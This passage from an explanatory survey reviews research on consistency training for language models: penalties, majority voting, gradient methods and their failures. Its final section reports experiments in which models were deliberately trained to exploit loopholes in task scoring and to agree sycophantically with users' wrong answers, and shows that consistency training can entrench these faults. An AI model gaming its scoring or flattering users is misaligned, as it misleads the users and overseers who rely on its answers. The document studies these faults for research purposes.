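Pres and colleagues argue that many faults of language models cannot be detected by any loss on single outputs. Their leading example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares the replies to two users who ask the same question but state different opinions.

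Their remedy uses the consistency function $\phi$ from the first section, which is 0 for a consistent pair of answers and −1 otherwise. If $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is an ordinary training objective to be maximised, such as the log-likelihood of the correct answers, there are three ways to add $\phi$:

- A hard constraint maximises $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ only over models with $\mathbb{E}[\phi]=0$.
- A soft constraint maximises $\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$, which is a consistency penalty.
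- A projection finds the consistent distribution $q$ closest to the model's own distribution $p_\theta$ and moves the model towards it, by maximising $\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\min_q \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$. (The paper prints a plus sign, but moving towards $q$ requires a minus.)

Ordinary gradient training cannot easily enforce a hard constraint, so Pres and colleagues suggest enforcing it when the model writes its answers, for instance by discarding any set of answers that contradict each other. For the soft constraint, they suggest reinforcement learning with $\phi$ as the reward.

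In the car photograph example, suppose the model samples an answer to each image independently and outputs "car" with probability 0.9 on the original and 0.1 on the copy. Both answers are "car" with probability 0.09 and both are "truck" with probability 0.09, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi]=-0.82$. Discarding conflicting pairs leaves "car" and "truck" equally likely. The projection gives the same result, because the closest consistent distribution is the model's own distribution conditioned on the two answers agreeing. If the probability of "car" on the copy is 0.4 instead, the agreed answer is "car" 86% of the time. Both methods favour the answer to which the model assigns higher probability overall, and they do so just as strongly when that answer is wrong.

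One objection is that somebody still has to write $\phi$ and collect related inputs, which may be as hard as fixing each fault directly. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than producing consistent answers, so a language model can be the judge. They accept that consistency could reduce accuracy on tasks that need sensitivity to context, and do not want models to be perfectly consistent. They hope that training on some relations will carry over to others, as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow new ones.

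### Pairs that the penalty does not cover

The consistency penalty averages over finitely many pairs, so the existence proof applies to it too. A rich enough hypothesis class contains two functions with the same penalised loss, only one of which is consistent on a pair outside that average.

The pairs need no labels, so a developer with 1,000 labelled photographs and a million unlabelled ones can apply the penalty to all of them. The earlier PAC learning calculation also applies to these pairs, with disagreement in place of error. With 1,000 functions to choose from and 231 unlabelled pairs, the probability is at least 99% that every function that gives consistent answers on all the pairs contradicts itself on at most 5% of new ones. This holds only if the new pairs come from the same distribution, and a class of functions as rich as a large network needs far more than 231 pairs.

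Unlike the version with labels, the same calculation cannot rule out a function that gives every input the same answer, because such a function passes the test on any number of pairs.

### Collapse to a constant answer

Training can find this solution. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the model strongly favoured "yes" when asked whether there was pleural effusion and slightly favoured "no" when asked whether there was pleural fluid, although the two terms mean the same thing.

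The model was first trained only to reduce the divergence between its answers to two wordings of the same question. Within one pass through the data, it was answering "Yes" to every question about every image, and its accuracy fell to chance.

They then added cross-entropy on the correct answer for both wordings, with equal weight, and trained small additions to the network on 500 labelled pairs. The second test set below came from a different source, with different patients and imaging protocols.

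| Test set | Changed answers, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions | 14.6% | 4.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| PadChest, 250 questions | 13.6% | 7.8% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

Accuracy on the first set fell by only three questions, which could easily be chance. The accuracy term clearly prevented the collapse. The penalty's contribution is less clear, because the comparison is with the original model and not with one trained only with cross-entropy on the same 500 pairs. That training would be ordinary data augmentation, which can by itself reduce how often answers change.

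Collapse can also be partial. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) took six guard models, which judge whether another model's response is safe, and trained them without labels. For each response, they generated paraphrases, computed a single target from the guard model's scores and moved every score towards it. When the target was the mean, the models changed their verdicts between paraphrases much less often, but apparently because they drifted towards calling everything safe. Their accuracy on a separate safety test fell slightly.

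To fix this, they chose the target more cautiously. They used the 25th percentile of the safety scores when a few paraphrases scored unusually high, the 75th when a few scored unusually low, and the 40th when the scores were roughly symmetric. Accuracy then rose for five of the six models, and by 1.6 percentage points on average over all six. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 36% to 15%.

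That average exaggerates the original problem because it gives equal weight to responses the model first rated clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe, and the rate for clearly safe responses was below 1% from the start. The improvement also did not carry over fully to new styles such as legalese and pirate talk. The rate on clearly safe responses rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian, though both models improved on clearly unsafe responses.

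The smaller ShieldGemma is the clearest example of a model becoming consistent without becoming accurate. Its average rate of changed verdicts fell from 35.0% to 6.5%, but its accuracy only rose from 48.0% to 49.1%, which is no better than chance.

### Letting the model vote on its own answers

A majority vote is another way to get a target without labels. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) gave a model each question in 4 to 15 prompt formats and treated its most common answer as the label, skipping questions with no majority. They used cross-entropy to train the model to give that answer in every format. They also added divergence terms that pulled its uncertain or dissenting predictions towards those from the formats where it was most confident.

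On 11 datasets, agreement between formats rose by 11.6 points on average for a Qwen model with three billion parameters. Its F1 score, which measures how well it identifies the right labels on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 8.9. The averages hide large differences:

| Dataset | Agreement, before | After | F1, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 (does one text imply another?) | 52.3% | 78.9% | 39.2 | 58.4 |
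| StoryCloze (which ending fits?) | 85.2% | 97.3% | 85.4 | 96.3 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 74.3% | 75.2% | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense?) | 85.0% | 87.0% | 11.5 | 10.0 |

Majority voting strengthens whichever answer the model already tends to give. If the model answers each wording of a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently of the other wordings, the majority answer across five wordings is right 68% of the time. If it answers each wording correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. On WSC and WiC, where the majority answers were least reliable, training made the model slightly more consistent but slightly less accurate.

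Most of the benefit came from the majority vote. Training with cross-entropy towards the majority answer, without the divergence terms, raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. Swarm distillation, an older penalty that pulls all the formats towards one another, lowered agreement by 0.4 points. This qualifies the argument of Pres and colleagues. Although a loss on single outputs cannot express agreement when its targets are fixed in advance, it can produce agreement when they come from comparing several outputs.

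When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement also rose in 64 of 80 combinations, and F1 rose in 74. They did not train on the three datasets where the method had worked poorly, which included WSC and WiC, so these figures cover only transfer from datasets where it had worked better.

### Does a penalty add anything to more wordings?

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared training methods on four models and found less support for a consistency penalty. The penalty, added to cross-entropy on the correct answers, was the average divergence between a model's outputs for every pair of wordings. It enforced consistency on data like the training data, but the gains did not transfer to the test datasets. Training on many wordings without the penalty gave the highest accuracy.

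This need not contradict the results for voting, because a consistency method can improve on a model with no further training and still add little to augmentation. Hejabi and colleagues compared their method with such a model, whereas Sadrieh's alternatives had also trained on many wordings with correct labels.

Sadrieh measures consistency by the variance of a model's scores across wordings. One version of the measure excludes questions that the model gets wrong in every wording, which would otherwise count as perfectly consistent.

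Changing the gradient instead of the loss produced the most consistent models. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings of the same examples gave gradients of opposite sign, and averaging the gradients shrank them by about a fifth. Sadrieh's method first discards small or randomly chosen gradient entries. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the gradients with that sign. If three wordings give a weight gradients of 3, 2 and −1, and none is discarded, the usual average is 1.33 and the new one is 2.5. When training adjusted all the weights, the method nearly halved the variance across wordings with little loss of accuracy.

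Basu found no benefit from a consistency penalty. Basu trained a request classifier on eight examples per class, with three altered copies of each, and penalized it when an example and its copy got different predictions. On a test with eight types of request, average consistency over five runs fell from 89.4% without the penalty to 89.0% with it, and accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.9%. On a harder test with 20 types, consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%.

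Basu's explanation is that the classifier's ordinary training already pulls examples of the same class together, so the penalty added little. The altered copies may also have been a problem, because the program made them by swapping, deleting or repeating words, and deleting a word from a short command can change its meaning. The harder test is weak evidence anyway, because accuracy was about 22% with or without the penalty, while the same kind of classifier reached 55% elsewhere in the paper.

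### When the consistent answer is a bad one

Training a model to agree with itself can strengthen its existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, then applied seven consistency methods. Some methods trained the model on answers it had generated or selected itself. Two others trained it to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue, by matching either its internal activations or its written answer.

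The table shows how often the rate of the misbehaviour fell across all the methods. For the two methods that remove cues, it also shows the average change in that rate, in percentage points.

| Trained fault | Runs in which it became rarer | Matching activations | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad harmful behaviour after narrow training | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
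| Relying on a misleading correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The sycophancy test used simple arithmetic. For example, a user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and ask whether that is right. The correct answer is 6, but a sycophantic model agrees with the user.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. Models exploited loopholes in many different ways, while sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. When a smaller and a larger model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for loopholes as for sycophancy.

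Training models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no scoring or selection, also reduced loophole exploitation, by 7.1 points, but left sycophancy almost unchanged. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8. So at least part of the reduction in loophole exploitation came from retraining on the model's own text, while the increase in sycophancy seems to come from how the methods select or refine answers.

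The artificial faults limit how far these results apply to ordinary models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without instruction tuning, but made almost no difference in the instruction-tuned version. Earlier work had found that training models to respond the same way with and without a cue reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani say the results differ because the earlier models usually gave honest answers without a cue, so training copied those answers, whereas their own models were already sycophantic without one.

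The same loss can therefore make a model's answers consistently right or consistently wrong, depending on its predictions before training. Agreement does not guarantee correctness, which has to come from labels or some other independent check.
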